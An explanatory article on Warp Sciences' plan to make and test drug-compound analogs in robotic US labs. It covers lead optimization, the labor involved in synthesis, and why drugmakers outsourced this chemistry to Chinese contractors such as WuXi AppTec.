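# Warp Sciences' plan to move drug-compound synthesis from Chinese contractors to US robotic labs

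## What has Warp Sciences said it will do?

Warp Sciences, a startup in the San Francisco Bay Area, plans to make and test drug molecules for other companies, with chemists doing most of the work at first and robots taking over more of it later. Kevin Weil, who used to run OpenAI's science unit, announced the company on 22 October 2026 with $215 million from investors. This work comes early in drug development, and US drugmakers have for years paid laboratories in China to do much of it.

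### From first hit to clinical candidate

Warp will start with small-molecule drugs. These are compounds that chemists synthesize, usually small enough to take as a pill. Aspirin and the statins that lower cholesterol are examples. Antibodies and other proteins, which manufacturers grow in living cells, need different laboratories and skills.

A small-molecule project normally begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a hit, a compound that measurably affects the target in a laboratory test. They may test hundreds of thousands of stored compounds, or have software propose structures and test the most promising. A hit is almost never a usable drug. It tends to bind weakly and may also bind to many other proteins, and researchers don't yet know how the body would process it.

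Chemists then spend some months on hit-to-lead work. Screens produce many false positives, so the chemists first confirm that each hit is real. They make a few close variants of the best hits and check whether activity changes with structure in a way they can understand. If it does, they have a lead, a compound worth the much larger effort of improving it.

That larger effort is lead optimization. A lead is a compound that does roughly the right thing to its target but has faults that would make it fail in a patient. The liver may destroy it within minutes, it may barely dissolve, or it may also block a channel that heart cells need to keep their rhythm. Chemists make analogs, which differ from the lead in one or a few parts of the structure, and test each one. For instance, replacing a hydrogen atom with fluorine where a liver enzyme attacks can make a compound last longer in the blood.

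Changing one property of a compound often changes others. The fluorine that slows the liver enzyme may also weaken the compound's binding to its target, and a greasy side group that strengthens binding often makes the compound harder to dissolve. Chemists can only partly predict these trade-offs, so they make a batch of analogs, measure them, and use the results to design the next batch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, reports that they usually make hundreds or thousands of versions of one promising molecule.

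Lead optimization ends when a single compound is good enough on every measure. This compound is called the clinical candidate (many chemists say "preclinical candidate", since no human has taken it yet). The drugmaker then makes a larger batch, tests its safety in animals, and files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the US Food and Drug Administration. Human trials can start only after that. All the work Warp has offered to do therefore comes before human trials and before the most expensive part of development.

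A drugmaker can buy nearly all of these steps from a contract research organization (CRO), a company that does laboratory or clinical research for drugmakers for a fee. Some CROs run clinical trials. Preclinical CROs do laboratory work, and they sell single steps or the whole process. ChemPartner, for example, advertises chemistry from hit discovery through hit-to-lead and candidate selection to the IND filing. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas offers computer-aided design, analog synthesis, laboratory assays, lead optimization, and scale-up of candidates for animal studies. SwRI is also a contract manufacturing organization, according to its *Pharmaceutical Development* page. Contract manufacturers produce a compound the client has already chosen, whereas a CRO in lead optimization helps the client choose it. By hiring a CRO, a biotech company of a dozen people can run a drug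 program without owning a laboratory.

### The launch

Warp operated without a public announcement until 22 October. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $215 million Series A, which is usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's account of the launch, reported that the round values Warp at $865 million including the new money, or $650 million without it. If all of the $215 million bought new shares, the new investors hold about a quarter of the company.

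In August, *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Weil was seeking at least $150 million at a valuation of at least $750 million. He exceeded both figures. The other investors include the venture firms IVP, Lux Capital, Premji Invest, Mayfield and Menlo Ventures, and individuals such as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong and OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar. Warp has about 20 employees and has raised more than $10 million for each of them. That is a lot for a service business, but Warp has to equip a chemistry laboratory and train AI models before it can do what it promises.

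Four people founded the company:

- Kevin Weil, the chief executive, was OpenAI's chief product officer before he joined its research side and started OpenAI for Science. He oversaw Prism, a workspace that puts AI models into scientists' daily work. He left in April 2026, just after his team released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research and drug discovery.
- Manohar Paluri, the chief technology officer, spent 14 years at Meta. He joined in 2012 as a computer vision researcher, helped set up its AI research laboratory, and became a vice president in 2024. He announced his departure in September.
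- DJ Patil, the chief operating officer, was the first US chief data scientist, a White House post, and a founding executive of the health insurer Devoted Health.
- Solomon Reisberg led medicinal chemistry at Terremoto Biosciences, a biotech company.

Judging by these careers, only Reisberg has made drug molecules for a living. The other three have experience in AI, data and product management, and Patil knows the insurance side of health care. The founding team looks more like an AI company's than a chemistry contractor's, but this need not be a weakness, since Warp has hired some chemists and can hire more.

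### The service

Warp's first product is making and testing analogs. A client brings a lead compound, Warp's chemists make variants of it and measure how they behave, and the client uses the measurements to decide what to try next and which compound to take forward. Ramesh (2026), in *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup*, reports that clients will choose which molecules to pursue and will keep control of their drug programs. Warp plans for AI to help design the experiments and for robots to carry them out.

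The founders say they will not compete with their customers. *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery* (Kumar, 2026) quotes a statement in which they wrote, "We're not developing drugs of our own." This matters to clients because a drugmaker that orders analogs has to disclose the structure of its lead compound, often before the patent on it is public, and would hesitate to disclose it to a company developing drugs for the same disease.

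The promise also limits how Warp can make money. A company that owns a successful drug can earn billions from it, but a CRO earns only its fee, whether the drug succeeds or fails, unless it negotiates a share. An $865 million valuation for a 20-person CRO makes sense only if investors expect Warp to do the work far more cheaply than existing contractors, do far more of it, or get something else of value out of the experiments.

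### Weil's two reasons

The first reason Weil gave for starting Warp is that a robotic laboratory produces data on which to train AI models for science. He told Bloomberg that frontier models have not yet changed drug research the way they have changed software engineering and mathematics, because "the field is so much more experimentally driven." A computer can test a model's code in seconds, but someone has to run an experiment to learn whether a reaction works or whether the product binds to its target.

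This reason seems to be the older of the two, at least in public. Sunil's August article, published when outsiders knew almost nothing else about the startup, cites a TechCrunch report that Weil had pitched it as a way to gather scientific data for AI models. The article does not mention China. This is weak evidence, since founders raising money tell reporters very little, but it suggests that the CRO may partly be a way to have clients pay for experiments that Warp wants to run anyway.

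The second reason, in Weil's account, is that the United States has let a critical capability move to China and should bring it back. In their statement, the founders say they want to "build the capacity to do it here in America." 凤凰网's *OpenAI前科学负责人创办Warp Sciences，融资2.15亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of TechCrunch's launch report, describes two aims: bringing home the synthesis of thousands of variants, which biotech companies have outsourced to contractors such as WuXi AppTec, and shielding drug development from geopolitical trouble in the supply chain. Weil also told Bloomberg that some drugmakers worry about sharing sensitive data with Chinese contractors.

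Neither reason requires the other, since a robotic laboratory in Shanghai or Basel could gather training data as well as one in California, and a US laboratory staffed entirely by people would bring the work home without any AI. Cost links the two in Warp's plan. O'Shei (2026), in *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery*, a blog post on The Robot Report's coverage, notes that labor costs more in the United States and that automated laboratories could offset the difference. If the robots work, Warp can charge a price that clients will accept, and the clients' orders will supply the data. If the robots don't work, Warp can still synthesize analogs by hand in California and record the results, but it would be paying American wages to do so, and security would be the only remaining reason to move the work from China.

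The data plan may also conflict with the promise to clients. A client that leaves a Chinese contractor because it worries about its data may not want Warp to use its reactions and measurements to train a model that serves its rivals. The founders have said that clients keep control of their programs, but the launch reports don't specify what Warp may do with the experimental results. Contracts could settle this in several ways, for example by letting Warp learn from how a reaction went but not from how the product performed against the target.

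### What exists and what is planned

At its launch, Warp had funding and about 20 employees, and according to Stanciuc the team had already bought robotic arms and AI chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026), an analysis for investors, places Warp's laboratory in South San Francisco.

The fully automated laboratory is still a plan. Warp has to connect commercially available robotic arms to instruments and train them to do the chemistry, in part from recordings of its chemists, who will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves. Ramesh describes a gradual start in which scientists work on customer projects while helping to develop and check the technology as the laboratory becomes more automated. The first analogs that Warp delivers may therefore be made largely by hand. That would be a sensible way to begin, but early customers' satisfaction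 would then be little evidence of how well the robots work. The founders expect automation to let laboratories run day and night, but that is further off, and the launch reports give no date for it.

It is unclear whether the CRO is open for business. In two articles that The American Bazaar published on 29 October, Kumar writes that Warp "is starting as" a preclinical CRO, while Ramesh writes that it plans to establish one. Neither reporter names a client. Warp was probably setting up the service at the time, and the two reporters chose different tenses to describe it.

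Nexithon Technologies noted on 26 October that Warp had no disclosed customer and no public product. Later coverage does not appear to report either, and it gives no price per compound, production rate or experimental result. Six weeks is a short time in chemistry, and CROs often keep their clients' names confidential, so we can infer little from the lack of named customers. The missing technical figures matter more, because O'Shei's test for Warp is whether its hardware can reliably carry out synthesis over several steps at a unit cost competitive with manual work overseas. Warp could publish its success rate and cost per compound without naming clients.

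## Why does making thousands of molecular variants take so much labor?

Chemists have to make, purify and check each analog before anyone can test it. They can share some of this work among similar compounds but repeat much of it for each one. Chemists call the rounds of lead optimization the design-make-test-analyze cycle.

### One round of the cycle

A round usually starts with a meeting where chemists look at the latest measurements and propose changes to the molecule, often with software that predicts how each change will affect potency or solubility. ChemExpress' *How Can Biotech Companies Successfully Outsource Small Molecule Drug Discovery* (2026), a contractor's guide, recommends that every analog answer a specific question, such as whether a change at one position slows breakdown in the liver. Choosing a batch takes a team one to three days, or a few hours with AI tools, according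 to the essay *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI*.

The chemists then plan a route by working backward from the finished molecule. They decide which bond to form last and how to get the two pieces it joins, then repeat this for each piece until they reach chemicals that somebody sells. Software can suggest a route in seconds, but the route may include a step that yields very little product, or conditions that don't suit the molecule. So the chemists check it against published reactions before ordering the building blocks. A supplier may deliver a common building block in days but take weeks to deliver a rare one. If nobody sells one, the chemists have to make it too.

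*Scaffold Hopping Provides Liver X Receptor Agonist*, a drug-chemistry paper, gives a typical recipe for forming an amide, the bond between a carboxylic acid and an amine. The chemists dissolve the acid and a coupling reagent in dry solvent under argon gas, slowly add the amine and a base, and stir the mixture at room temperature for 15 hours. The mixture can be left unattended for most of that time. For the reaction itself, the chemists' manual work is to weigh, dissolve and add the chemicals, and later to check whether the reaction has finished.

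Chemists then do the work-up, separating the product from most of the reagents. In this recipe they add ammonia solution, extract the mixture three times with another solvent, dry the combined extracts over a salt and evaporate the solvent. They purify what remains by chromatography, washing it through a column of silica, which different compounds leave at different times, and collecting the portions that contain the product. Work-up and purification can easily take half a day. If the product is only an intermediate, the chemists start again with the next reaction. Making a new compound takes at least three reactions, and about six on average, according to Williams, Pickett and colleagues (2026), in *Query Matters*.

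The chemists also have to show that they made the right molecule. They use mass spectrometry to weigh it, nuclear magnetic resonance to see how its atoms connect, and chromatography to check how pure the sample is. Purity matters because a small amount of a very potent impurity can make a weak compound look active.

Biologists then test the sample. To measure potency, they expose the target to a series of concentrations and find the one that blocks half its activity. Other tests measure how much of the compound dissolves, how quickly liver enzymes break it down, and whether it harms cells or blocks the heart channel. The usual set of tests takes five to ten working days. Laboratories run most of them on plates with hundreds of small wells, so testing 50 compounds takes little longer than testing 10, but synthesis doesn't scale nearly as well.

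### Which step sets the pace

Williams and colleagues calculate that a round takes at least 13 days, with six reactions at a day each and seven days of testing. They call a day per reaction a significant underestimate when chemists have to work out the route or adjust the conditions. The essay on accelerating the cycle puts a round at 35 days, including 21 for synthesis, based on figures from AstraZeneca and the wider industry. So testing takes slightly longer than synthesis if all the chemistry works the first time, but in practice synthesis seems to take about twice as long. *Accelerating compound synthesis in drug discovery* (Nippa, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) also describes synthesis as a significant bottleneck, especially for complex molecules.

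The essay compares two ways of shortening the 35-day round:

| Stage | Typical round (days) | Design 100 times faster | Synthesis and testing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Make | 21 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Test | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Analyze | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 33 | 19.5 |

Design takes two days, so making it instant would save only two days. On the same figures, doubling the speed of synthesis alone would shorten the round to 24.5 days. In real projects, rounds overlap somewhat because chemists often start on new analogs before all the old results are in, but most of their waiting is still for compounds.

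Better design can also save labor by reducing the number of compounds needed to reach a candidate. According to the essay, the AI drug company Exscientia has reached candidates with 150 to 250 compounds. The review *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* reports that the team behind the drug candidate INS018_055 needed fewer than 80, but cautions that such savings don't yet generalize to other programs. These cases are also known because they succeeded, and a program that made 80 compounds and found nothing would be much less likely to appear in a review.

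AI has also begun to help with the chemistry. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes how Google's Gemini 4 model, working with the company's AI and automated laboratory, devised and validated a new chemical process in 31 days. Many projects could use such a process, but each would still have to run it on its own analogs and purify the products.

Some people in the field doubt that faster synthesis would matter much. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, in *Chemistry is rarely the rate-limiting process in getting a drug to market*, expects faster ways of making familiar kinds of compounds to have minimal effects, because clinical trials cost so much more. The time that faster synthesis could save is also limited. Williams and colleagues estimate that preclinical discovery takes about four of the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug. If a team spent all four years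 in 35-day rounds, doubling the speed of synthesis would save about 14 months. That would be valuable to a company whose patent is running or whose rival is ahead, but most of the wait for a new drug would remain.

People in the industry also disagree about what holds up the early work. Sygnature Discovery's *Why Decision Making, Not Experiments, Is the Real Bottleneck in Drug Discovery*, adapted from an April 2026 talk by Allan Jordan, argues that projects don't usually stall on experiments. Gaston-Mathé, in *Drug discovery's weakest link*, blames synthesis. Sygnature sells scientific advice along with its laboratory work, and Gaston-Mathé's company, Iktos, sells AI for drug discovery, so each has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem it chose. Both could be right about different projects, since getting one batch of compounds a week earlier won't help a team much if it takes a month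 to agree on the next.

### A lead with 300 possible analogs

Suppose a lead compound has a fixed core and two positions, A and B, that chemists can change. With 20 options for A and 15 for B, there are 20 × 15 = 300 possible analogs. An amide coupling attaches the group at A. A Suzuki coupling, a palladium-catalyzed reaction that joins two carbon atoms, attaches the group at B.

Apart from the core, the team needs only 35 building blocks. It can run the 15 Suzuki couplings first, divide each product into 20 portions, and run a different amide coupling on each portion. That takes 315 reactions, compared with 600 if the chemists made every analog separately. But 300 of those reactions are final steps, and each leaves a different product to purify and check. If each product took only two hours of hands-on work, one chemist would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, even if nothing failed.

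Much of that effort would be wasted. If one of the groups at A makes the molecule almost insoluble, it will probably do so no matter which group is at B, so the team can learn this from one or two compounds instead of 15.

So the team might begin with 14 analogs. Eight have new groups at A and keep the lead's group at B, and six have new groups at B and keep the lead's group at A. If three of the new A groups improve potency and two of the new B groups slow breakdown by the liver, the chemists would next make the six combinations of these, and perhaps four analogs with untried groups that resemble the successful ones. After two rounds they would have made 24 of the 300 and would have a fair idea of which others are worth making.

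Chemists have a formal version of this reasoning, called Free-Wilson analysis. Yonchev and Bajorath (2020), in *Integrating computational lead optimization diagnostics with analog design and candidate selection*, combine potency prediction of this kind with software for judging how far a project has come. The method assumes that each group adds a fixed amount to potency (on a logarithmic scale), whatever the other group is:

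potency = lead's potency + effect of the change at A + effect of the change at B

The 34 unknowns are the potency of the lead, the effects of the 19 other groups at A, and the effects of the 14 other groups at B. With perfect measurements of 34 well-chosen compounds, including the lead, the team could predict the potency of the other 266.

The assumption often fails. A new group at A can shift how the molecule sits in the protein, so a group at B that used to fit no longer does. *DrugGym* (Retchin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a simulation of drug discovery programs, also stresses "activity cliffs", where changing a single atom creates or destroys potency. The team therefore has to make the analogs it expects to work best to find out whether they do.

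Potency is also not the only property that matters. Retchin and colleagues write that human teams usually improve binding first, even if other properties get worse, and repair those later. In their simulated programs, solubility fell as binding improved. One analog is unlikely to be best on every measure, so the team has to decide how much potency to give up for, say, a compound that dissolves. Sometimes it has to go back to an earlier compound and try another direction.

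A team must also choose between testing the analogs most likely to do well and testing those whose results would most improve its predictions. Williams and colleagues simulated this choice with about three million analogs of one core, again with two variable positions. A program picked a batch, received a score for each compound, and used the scores to improve its predictions before picking again. When it always picked the analogs with the best predicted scores, its predictions got worse for compounds outside its training data. When it picked the analogs with the least certain predictions, 37 of its final top 50 were among the best 1% of all the compounds scored.

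This is some evidence for spending part of a budget on informative compounds, but the scores were computer estimates of binding, and the program received 1,500 of them over 30 rounds. Many real projects make fewer compounds than that in total and can't wait as long to make good ones.

### Why chemists can't mass-produce analogs

A drug factory can make one compound by the ton because its engineers spend months perfecting the recipe, and every later batch benefits from that work. A chemist making a variant typically needs only milligrams of it, once, so perfecting the recipe isn't worth the time. The chemist instead tries a standard recipe and deals with whatever goes wrong.

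In the 300-analog example, one of the 20 amines may be bulky and react slowly. Another may have a second reactive site, which the chemist has to cover with a protecting group before the reaction and uncover afterward, adding two steps. Some of the boronic acids that supply the group at B break down in the hot reaction mixture before they couple. The products also stick to silica to different degrees, so a purification that works for one may fail for the next.

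Even "general" procedures leave many details open. *Optimization of Selectivity and Pharmacokinetic Properties of Salt-Inducible Kinase Inhibitors*, a paper on the lead optimization that produced GLPG3312, has one general procedure for amide couplings, which allows 1.2 to 10 equivalents of the amine and a reaction time from 15 minutes to overnight, so someone had to settle these details for each compound.

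Some compounds never reach a test. *Large library docking for cannabinoid-1 receptor agonists with reduced side effects* describes a project in which researchers ordered 60 compounds from Enamine, a supplier whose catalog lists molecules it expects to be able to make on request. The 60 were relatively easy to make, since they came from that catalog, but Enamine made only 52. Six of those didn't dissolve well enough to test, which left 46. The researchers then had 11 to 30 analogs made for each of the four best hits, and designed further rounds around specific hypotheses.

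Chemists reduce the trouble by relying on the same few reactions. Amide formation and the Suzuki coupling make up more than half of the reactions used to discover and develop drugs, according to a 2014 analysis cited by Chemistry World. Brown and Boström compared medicinal chemistry papers from 1984 and 2014 and found that most of the common reactions of 1984 were still in use. The only newcomer was the family of carbon-carbon couplings that includes the Suzuki reaction, according to a summary of their work in Fisher Scientific's *Five of the Most Useful Transformations in Modern Organic Synthesis*. *Expanding the medicinal chemistry synthetic toolbox* (Boström, Brown and colleagues, 2018) adds that a small number of purchasable building blocks dominate too.

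Chemists keep using these reactions mainly because they are reliable. They work on molecules with basic nitrogen atoms, which almost every drug has, and use off-the-shelf reagents that don't catch fire in air. Chemistry World's *Fancy new reactions don’t necessarily make more diverse compounds* defends the habit, arguing that variety now comes mostly from the building blocks and that amide couplings yield new compounds faster and more reliably than almost anything else. A laboratory that did only a few reactions very well, with people or robots, could probably carry out the last step for a large share of analogs. It would still need cores and unusual building blocks, which often take longer, less standard routes to make.

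### Compounds and chemists per program

Estimates of how many compounds a program makes vary widely. The essay on accelerating the cycle gives 500 to 1,200 as typical, while Retchin and colleagues write that a typical program may make and test thousands. The review of AI-driven synthesis reports that INS018_055 took 92% to 98% fewer compounds than a traditional program, which implies 1,000 to 4,000 for the traditional program. The figures probably cover different stages of the work, and some may include failed programs. About half of programs never produce a preclinical candidate, according to Retchin and colleagues, but chemists still have to make compounds for them.

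Companies rarely publish how many compounds one chemist makes in a year, but the assumptions in *Query Matters* allow a rough estimate. A chemist who works 230 days a year, runs one reaction a day and needs six reactions per compound will finish about 38 compounds. Most chemists run several reactions at once and use one batch of an intermediate for many analogs, which might raise the number to about 100, while failed reactions lower it. At those rates, a program of 1,000 compounds takes 10 to 26 chemist-years.

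Adding chemists speeds up a project only to a point. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* (Yu, 2012), which describes a model built at the drugmaker Eisai, assumes that a project with half its planned scientists takes twice as long, and that members of larger groups lose more time to meetings and reports. Under those assumptions, adding scientists to a research group beyond a certain size produces no more candidates. Below that size, a company that wants results sooner has to pay for more people at once. A program that needs 20 chemist-years would occupy ten chemists, nearly the whole staff of a small biotech company, for two years.

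## Why did drug companies send this work to China?

A biotech company that needs ten chemists for two years can hire them and build a laboratory, or it can pay a contractor for both. In the early 2000s Chinese contractors began selling this work well below American prices, and they could put a large team on a project quickly. Price seems to have mattered most at first, but as Chinese wages rose, speed and convenience probably did more to keep the work there.

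### From one laboratory to 35,000 employees

Drug companies first outsourced some chemistry at home. In 1999, Pfizer signed multiyear agreements with four contractors in the United States and Britain, PharmTech reports. Pfizer ended three of the agreements in 2005. One of those three contractors, ArQule in Massachusetts, left contract chemistry that year to develop its own cancer drugs.

Pfizer's first orders from China, in 2003, were for previously made compounds that it needed in slightly larger amounts, according to Chemistry World. Such repeat work seldom fails, so it was a safe way to try out a new contractor.

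WuXi AppTec, now the largest of the Chinese contractors, began in 2000 with four founders and a 650-square-meter laboratory, according to its *2018 Corporate Social Responsibility Report*. It began selling synthetic chemistry services in 2001. By 2004 it was also developing manufacturing processes and making material for clients' research, and it added biological testing soon afterward. Revenue rose from $3.1 million in 2002 to $69.9 million in 2006, according to the *Prospectus* (2007) it published under its original name, WuXi PharmaTech, when it sold shares in New York. By then it had 70 customers, including nine of the world's ten largest drugmakers, and nearly all its revenue came from the United States.

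WuXi AppTec took its present name in 2008 after buying AppTec, an American testing company, for $151 million plus debt. The purchase gave it biologics testing and a US base (Outsourcing-Pharma, *WuXi PharmaTech makes its first acquisition*, 2008). In a case study of the deal, MacroPolo (2016) explains that WuXi bought these skills because it thought they were too difficult to develop itself. Later acquisitions took it into clinical research.

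WuXi also had competitors in China. GEN (2009), a biotechnology trade magazine, described ChemPartner in Shanghai as hiring more than 1,200 scientists. Two Beijing contractors, BioDuro and Chemizon, had American founders.

WuXi AppTec's revenue in 2025 was RMB45.5 billion, or roughly $6.5 billion, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. US customers supplied 72% of the revenue from the businesses it was keeping. In the first half of 2026, total revenue rose 39% to RMB28.9 billion, or $4.2 billion as converted in Yicai's *China's WuXi AppTec Hits Limit Up as First-Half Profit Soars 29%* (2026). The company had 35,584 employees at the end of June and had delivered more than 440,000 new compounds in 12 months, about 1,200 a day, according to its *Announcement of the Unaudited Interim Results* (2026).

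These compounds bring in only a small part of WuXi's revenue. Its chemistry division had revenue of RMB25.0 billion in the first half of 2026. Developing and manufacturing small molecules brought in RMB15.0 billion, and peptides and oligonucleotides (short chains of amino acids or of DNA-like units) brought in RMB7.3 billion. The remaining RMB2.7 billion, less than a tenth of WuXi's total revenue, is presumably mostly from discovery chemistry, the work Warp wants to do.

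But discovery chemistry brings WuXi later work as well as fees. In 2025, 310 molecules moved from WuXi's discovery service to its development service. If one of them becomes a drug, WuXi may manufacture it for years. WuXi could therefore accept a thin profit on analogs more easily than a company that sells only analogs.

### Paying by the chemist

WuXi sold much of its early chemistry through full-time-equivalent (FTE) contracts. Under these contracts, the client pays a fixed rate for each chemist for an agreed period, often a year. The chemists work only for that client but remain the contractor's employees. At WuXi, the rate generally included materials and didn't change with the workload, overtime or changes the client made to the assignment.

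WuXi also sold chemistry for a fee per job. The price was often fixed or capped, and much of the revenue depended on success. If a synthesis took three times as long as expected, WuXi bore much of the cost, so it had good reason to charge more for difficult compounds or decline them.

Under an FTE contract, the client takes that risk. If ten chemists spend a month on a route that fails, the client pays for the month. In return, the client can change the plan every week without negotiating a new price. This suits lead optimization because nobody can list all the compounds at the start.

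However, the contractor earns the same whether its team makes 50 compounds or 100. The client needs its own experienced chemist to set priorities and notice when work is slow. The contractor also wants the client to renew the contract, which limits how slowly its team can work.

Outsourcing let small biotech companies pay for chemistry as they used it instead of investing in a laboratory. Many start from a discovery in biology and own no chemistry laboratory. According to WuXi PharmaTech's prospectus, they could get chemistry from a large drugmaker by giving up rights to future products or selling it shares, but many preferred to outsource. WuXi wrote the prospectus to sell its own shares, but the reasoning is sound. A startup that hires ten contract chemists keeps the rights to its drug, and if the project fails, it can let the contract end instead of closing a laboratory.

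### Wages and subsidies

WuXi estimated in 2007 that experienced scientists in China earned 20% to 30% of what their American counterparts did. Clients saved less than this wage gap suggests, because a contractor's rate also has to cover solvents, instruments, buildings and profit, and Chinese wages had been rising for years by 2015. Outsourced Pharma (2015) put the yearly rate for a process development chemist at well over $200,000 in the United States and under $100,000 in China.

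Even so, the savings were large for a small company. At those rates, a program that needed 20 chemist-years would have cost more than $4 million in the United States and less than $2 million in China. These estimates are rough because process development is a different job from making analogs and the rates are more than a decade old.

India was even cheaper, at about half the Chinese rate, so price alone can't explain why so much of the work went to China.

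Some people in the industry doubted that the rates meant much. Peter Meltzer, who ran the chemistry company Organix, told GEN (2009) that FTE costs alone were "of limited relevance". Umar Hayat of Anacor Pharmaceuticals, which sent early development work to both China and India, said that managers watch expenses, but problems with time and quality are harder to see. A chemist with a low rate may cost more per useful result if the compounds arrive late or impure.

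American critics also argue that the prices were never fair. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, reports in *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) that founders and investors have told it that Chinese companies undercut American ones with artificially low prices. The commission adds that China has prioritized biotechnology for 20 years and steered state money into it.

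WuXi received state help, including tax holidays, cash subsidies, and advantages on land and utilities. But the tax holidays look too small to explain its prices. In 2006 it earned $9.3 million before tax and paid $0.4 million in tax. At 24%, the highest normal rate that WuXi PharmaTech lists for its main operations, the tax would have been $2.2 million, or about 3% of revenue.

WuXi also does not seem to sell its chemistry at a loss. Its laboratory services had a gross margin of 56% in 2006, and its chemistry division had the same margin in the first half of 2026. Discovery work may earn less than the division as a whole, and smaller contractors may have priced their work differently. Still, low wages explain WuXi's early prices better than subsidies do.

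### Chemists, speed and supplies

Few other countries could supply as many chemists as China. WuXi's prospectus cites an estimate of 200,000 science graduates a year, and the company hired more than 700 scientists in 2006. About 5% of its staff in 2007 had doctorates and 36% had master's degrees. According to Chemistry World, chemists who returned to China after training or working in the West were crucial because they had skills that the new contractors lacked.

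WuXi, which had more than 1,100 discovery chemists in 2007, could also start a project quickly by moving people from other projects. A startup in Boston might need most of a year to recruit ten chemists and equip a laboratory. WuXi's clients paid nothing extra for overtime. Stanciuc says drugmakers have long used Chinese firms for this work because of both speed and cost.

Some claims about how much time outsourcing saves were exaggerated. WuXi's prospectus cites the consultancy Frost & Sullivan as saying that outsourcing drug discovery can cut the time to market by as much as 30%. With a typical development time, that would save three to four and a half years, about as long as all of preclinical discovery, which outsourcing can shorten but not eliminate.

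Nearby suppliers probably helped too, since a contractor may get a rare building block sooner if its maker is close by. GEN (2006) quoted an industry scientist who named a "well-established chemical industry" as an attraction of both India and China. The researchers and trade reporters who discuss this advantage don't appear to have measured how many days it saved. The advantage may have grown with the trade, since thousands of chemists in Shanghai would give suppliers a good reason to open there. By June 2026, analyses from the Cure Innovation Index put Chinese companies ahead in raw materials, manufacturing scale and contract capacity, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *US biotech leadership at risk as China dominates manufacturing* (2026).

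Using one contractor for many steps saves time between steps. Once a client picks a drug candidate, the recipe for making milligrams has to be adapted to make kilograms. If the same company does both, its process chemists can ask the people who first made the compound what went wrong. Leaving for a new contractor is harder because the client has to transfer the recipe, samples and analytical methods, and often has to repeat some of the work.

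Large drugmakers that hoped to sell drugs in China also had something to gain from doing research there. The National Academies list market entry among the main drivers of offshoring, along with cost, skilled people and time to market.

Large companies didn't outsource everything at once. In 2011 Kerry Spear of Sunovion Pharmaceuticals said that the company considered medicinal chemists' traditional work to be core "at least for now" and kept it in-house. Chemjobber (2011), a blog on chemists' careers, told students considering synthetic chemistry to think carefully about his words. The warning was reasonable because routine synthesis was the easiest work for a drugmaker to outsource.

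### How many companies depend on China

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry trade group, surveyed its members in spring 2024, while Congress was debating the BIOSECURE Act, and 134 people at 124 companies responded. Fierce Pharma, which obtained a copy of the results, reports that most respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees and about 19% at companies with more than 1,000.

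Of the respondents, 79% had at least one contract or product that involved a Chinese contractor, and about 9% had more than 25. For preclinical and clinical services the share was 74%, according to Nexithon Technologies, which credits Reuters. BIO also asked how long it would take to change contractors:

| Type of work | Share giving this estimate | Estimated time to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical and clinical services | 85% | 6 months to 6 years |
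| Production of marketed drugs | 52% | 2 to 8 years |

The survey is good evidence that Chinese contracts were common among BIO's members, but weaker evidence of how much the members depended on them, because it counts a company with one small order in Shanghai the same as one that does all its chemistry there. BIO has about 1,200 members, and those with Chinese contracts had more reason to answer. The preclinical and clinical category also includes work other than chemical synthesis, such as toxicology and making proteins.

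Analog synthesis probably belongs near the short end of the range, because a new laboratory for making research compounds doesn't need the regulatory approval that a change in how a company makes a marketed drug does. Respondents to an earlier poll, BioCentury's *Anti-China bills portend massive blow to biotech* (2024), worried mainly about replacing manufacturing capacity. Finding enough chemists at a similar price could still take a while, especially if many companies switched at once.

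L.E.K. Consulting (2024) surveyed life sciences companies after BIO did and reported that 68% were making adjustments, though many were still keen to work with Chinese partners. US companies' confidence in Chinese CROs had fallen by 32%, and in Chinese contract manufacturers by 49%, according to Fierce Pharma's *BIOSECURE Act hurts US biopharma industry's confidence in Chinese partners*. Both figures are changes in average ratings, on a scale of 0 to 10, from before the debate over the bill. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported in July that companies had done little in response to the bill.

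BIO later asked its members how long they would need to find other suppliers if tariffs came suddenly. According to Bio.News' *BIO survey*, 80% would need at least 12 months and 44% would need more than two years. The question wasn't specific to China, so the answers can't be used to update the 2024 figures.

WuXi's sales are a better guide to what clients did afterward. Its revenue from US customers rose 34% in 2025. Peptides and oligonucleotides supplied almost three-quarters of the company's growth that year, so the increase is weak evidence of demand for analogs. But WuXi delivered more than 420,000 compounds in 2025 and slightly more in the 12 months to June 2026, so clients had not left its discovery chemists in large numbers. In August 2026, two months after the Pentagon listed it as tied to China's military, the company raised its revenue forecast for the year.

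### Was outsourcing a strategic mistake?

Adam Bain has called the outsourcing a strategic mistake by US drug companies. He is an investor in Warp, so he has a financial interest in drugmakers agreeing with him.

A small biotech startup with money for two years could buy about twice as much chemistry in China as in the United States, and some startups could not have paid American prices at all. Without Chinese contractors, some of that work would have gone to American chemists, but some projects would never have begun.

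Drug companies also spent more on their own research as outsourcing grew, at least at first. According to figures from the research firm Kalorama Information, which WuXi cited in its prospectus, the US industry's internal research spending rose from $18 billion in 1997 to $27 billion in 2005. Outsourced spending rose from $2 billion to $13 billion over the same years, and most of it went to clinical services. These totals don't separate chemistry from other research, so it's unclear from them whether drugmakers employed fewer chemists.

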